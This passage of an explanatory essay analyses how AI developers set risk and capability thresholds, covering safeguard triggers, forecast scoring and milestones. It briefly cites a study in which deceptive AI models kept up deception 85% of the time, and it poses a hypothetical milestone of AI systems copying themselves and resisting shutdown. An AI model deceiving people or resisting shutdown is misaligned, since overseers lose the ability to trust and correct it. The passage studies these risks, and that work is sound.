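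Some regulators are also stricter about larger accidents. The Dutch limit for nuclear plants is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people and 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100. The permitted probability falls a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold, whereas under the cost–loss model it would fall tenfold.

Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds are the right standard in principle, but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for companies to apply them directly. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use these to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because companies can test a model's capabilities.

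A simplified example with invented figures shows how the steps connect. Suppose a company will accept an added risk of at most 1 in 1,000 a year that its model leads to a biological attack. It estimates a 10% chance that some group will attempt an attack in a given year, and a 1% chance that an attempt succeeds without AI. The added risk is:

0.10 × (chance of success with the model − 0.01)

This stays within the limit if the chance of success with the model is at most 2%. The company therefore sets its capability threshold at a model that doubles an attacker's chance of success, and looks for a test that would detect such a model.

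If the chance of an attempt were 1% a year instead of 10%, the model could raise the chance of success to 11% before reaching the limit, so the same test would have a very different pass mark. Officials can measure whether a model has reached a capability threshold, but where they set the threshold still depends on the uncertain forecast. This is why Koessler and colleagues say that risk estimates should inform capability thresholds but not determine them.

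They also worry that companies will produce conveniently low estimates. One remedy they mention is to break a risk into stages, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, and have different assessors estimate each one. This makes the total harder to manipulate, but it has the same flaw as mixing the answers in Bates's survey. If a model that makes one stage easier probably makes the others easier too, multiplying separate averages will understate the risk.

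### When a developer cannot rule out danger

Tests of dangerous capabilities often give unclear results, so developers have to decide how to treat a model that might be over the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse and tighter security against theft of the model. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for these protections, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had done for earlier models. In July 2025 OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry without definite evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

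Both companies in effect used the upper-end rule, acting because the upper end of their range of possible capabilities was above the threshold. The rule is easier to defend here than for the probability of extinction, because test results limit how high the upper end can plausibly go. Anthropic, for instance, concluded that Claude Opus 4 did not need the next higher level of protection.

We can evaluate such a trigger as a yes/no forecast. The event is that the model has the dangerous capability, and an alarm means that the developer applies the safeguards. Suppose that 10% of new models have the capability (the figures here are invented). One developer raises an alarm only when tests show that a model has it, and another whenever tests cannot rule it out.

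| | "Shown to be dangerous" | "Cannot rule it out" |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| False alarm rate F | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 26% | 74% |
| Dangerous models among those that raise no alarm | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| V when α = 0.05 | −0.08 | 0.59 |
| V when α = 0.4 | 0.38 | −0.85 |

Here L is the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model without protection. For a safeguard with a low cost–loss ratio, such as a filter on questions about pathogens (α = 0.05), the "cannot rule it out" trigger is much better, even though three-quarters of its alarms are false. For a step with a high ratio, such as cancelling a release (α = 0.4), the developer would do better to wait for stronger evidence. A developer could sensibly use both triggers for the same model, adding filters when it cannot rule out the danger and withholding the model only when the evidence is stronger.

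Nobody knows the real values of H and F. Developers have assessed few models near these thresholds, and a false alarm is hard to recognise afterwards, because an absence of attacks might mean that the safeguards worked. Researchers could learn more by following up both alarms and all-clears with slower, more expensive tests, such as controlled studies comparing novices with and without access to an unfiltered model. Testing only the alarms would reveal false alarms but no misses.

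The trigger may also become less informative over time. If models improve faster than the tests, developers will be unable to rule out danger for almost any new model, and F will approach 1. A trigger that always fires is the same as always protecting, which may be right for cheap safeguards, but the tests then contribute nothing to the decision.

### Forecasts that can be checked

The same approach can apply to forecasts of what future models will do as well as to tests of existing ones. Questions such as whether an AI system will pass a particular test by next year, or cause a given amount of damage, can be answered soon enough to score the forecaster. About 50 independent forecasts of 30% are usually enough to tell a calibrated forecaster from one whose 30% events happen only 15% of the time. Checking a stated probability of 1% would take far more forecasts. Similarly, Koessler and colleagues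 recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm to improve estimates of the larger risks.

A milestone M divides the probability of catastrophe into parts that forecasters can and cannot check:

P(catastrophe) = P(M) × P(catastrophe if M) + P(not M) × P(catastrophe if not M)

A track record can correct P(M), but the two conditional probabilities remain matters of judgement. Lohn gives the example of a study in which AI models that had behaved deceptively kept up the deception 85% of the time. Researchers can measure such a rate, but they cannot infer from it how society would respond to a deceptive system.

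Milestones can still make a decision easier. In an invented example, the measure in question has a threshold of 1%. Let M be an independent finding by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves and resist being shut down. Forecasters with a good record give M a 20% chance, and people put the risk of catastrophe at 0.5–50% if M happens and 0.05–0.8% if it does not.

| | Range for the risk | Weight on the upper end needed to justify the measure |
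|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.14–10.6% | 8% |
| If M happens | 0.5–50% | 1% |
| If M does not happen | 0.05–0.8% | No weight is enough |

If the milestone does not happen, everyone can agree to do without the measure. If it does happen, the lowest estimates are still below the threshold, but only someone who gave the highest estimates almost no weight would reject the measure.

Real milestones may separate the two cases less sharply. The doubters and the worried specialists expected a finding much like M to close only about 5% of the gap between them. Each side would also have an incentive to reinterpret the finding once it arrived. Governments could reduce that problem by agreeing in advance, as relief agencies do before floods, which finding would trigger which measure and who would decide whether each finding had occurred.
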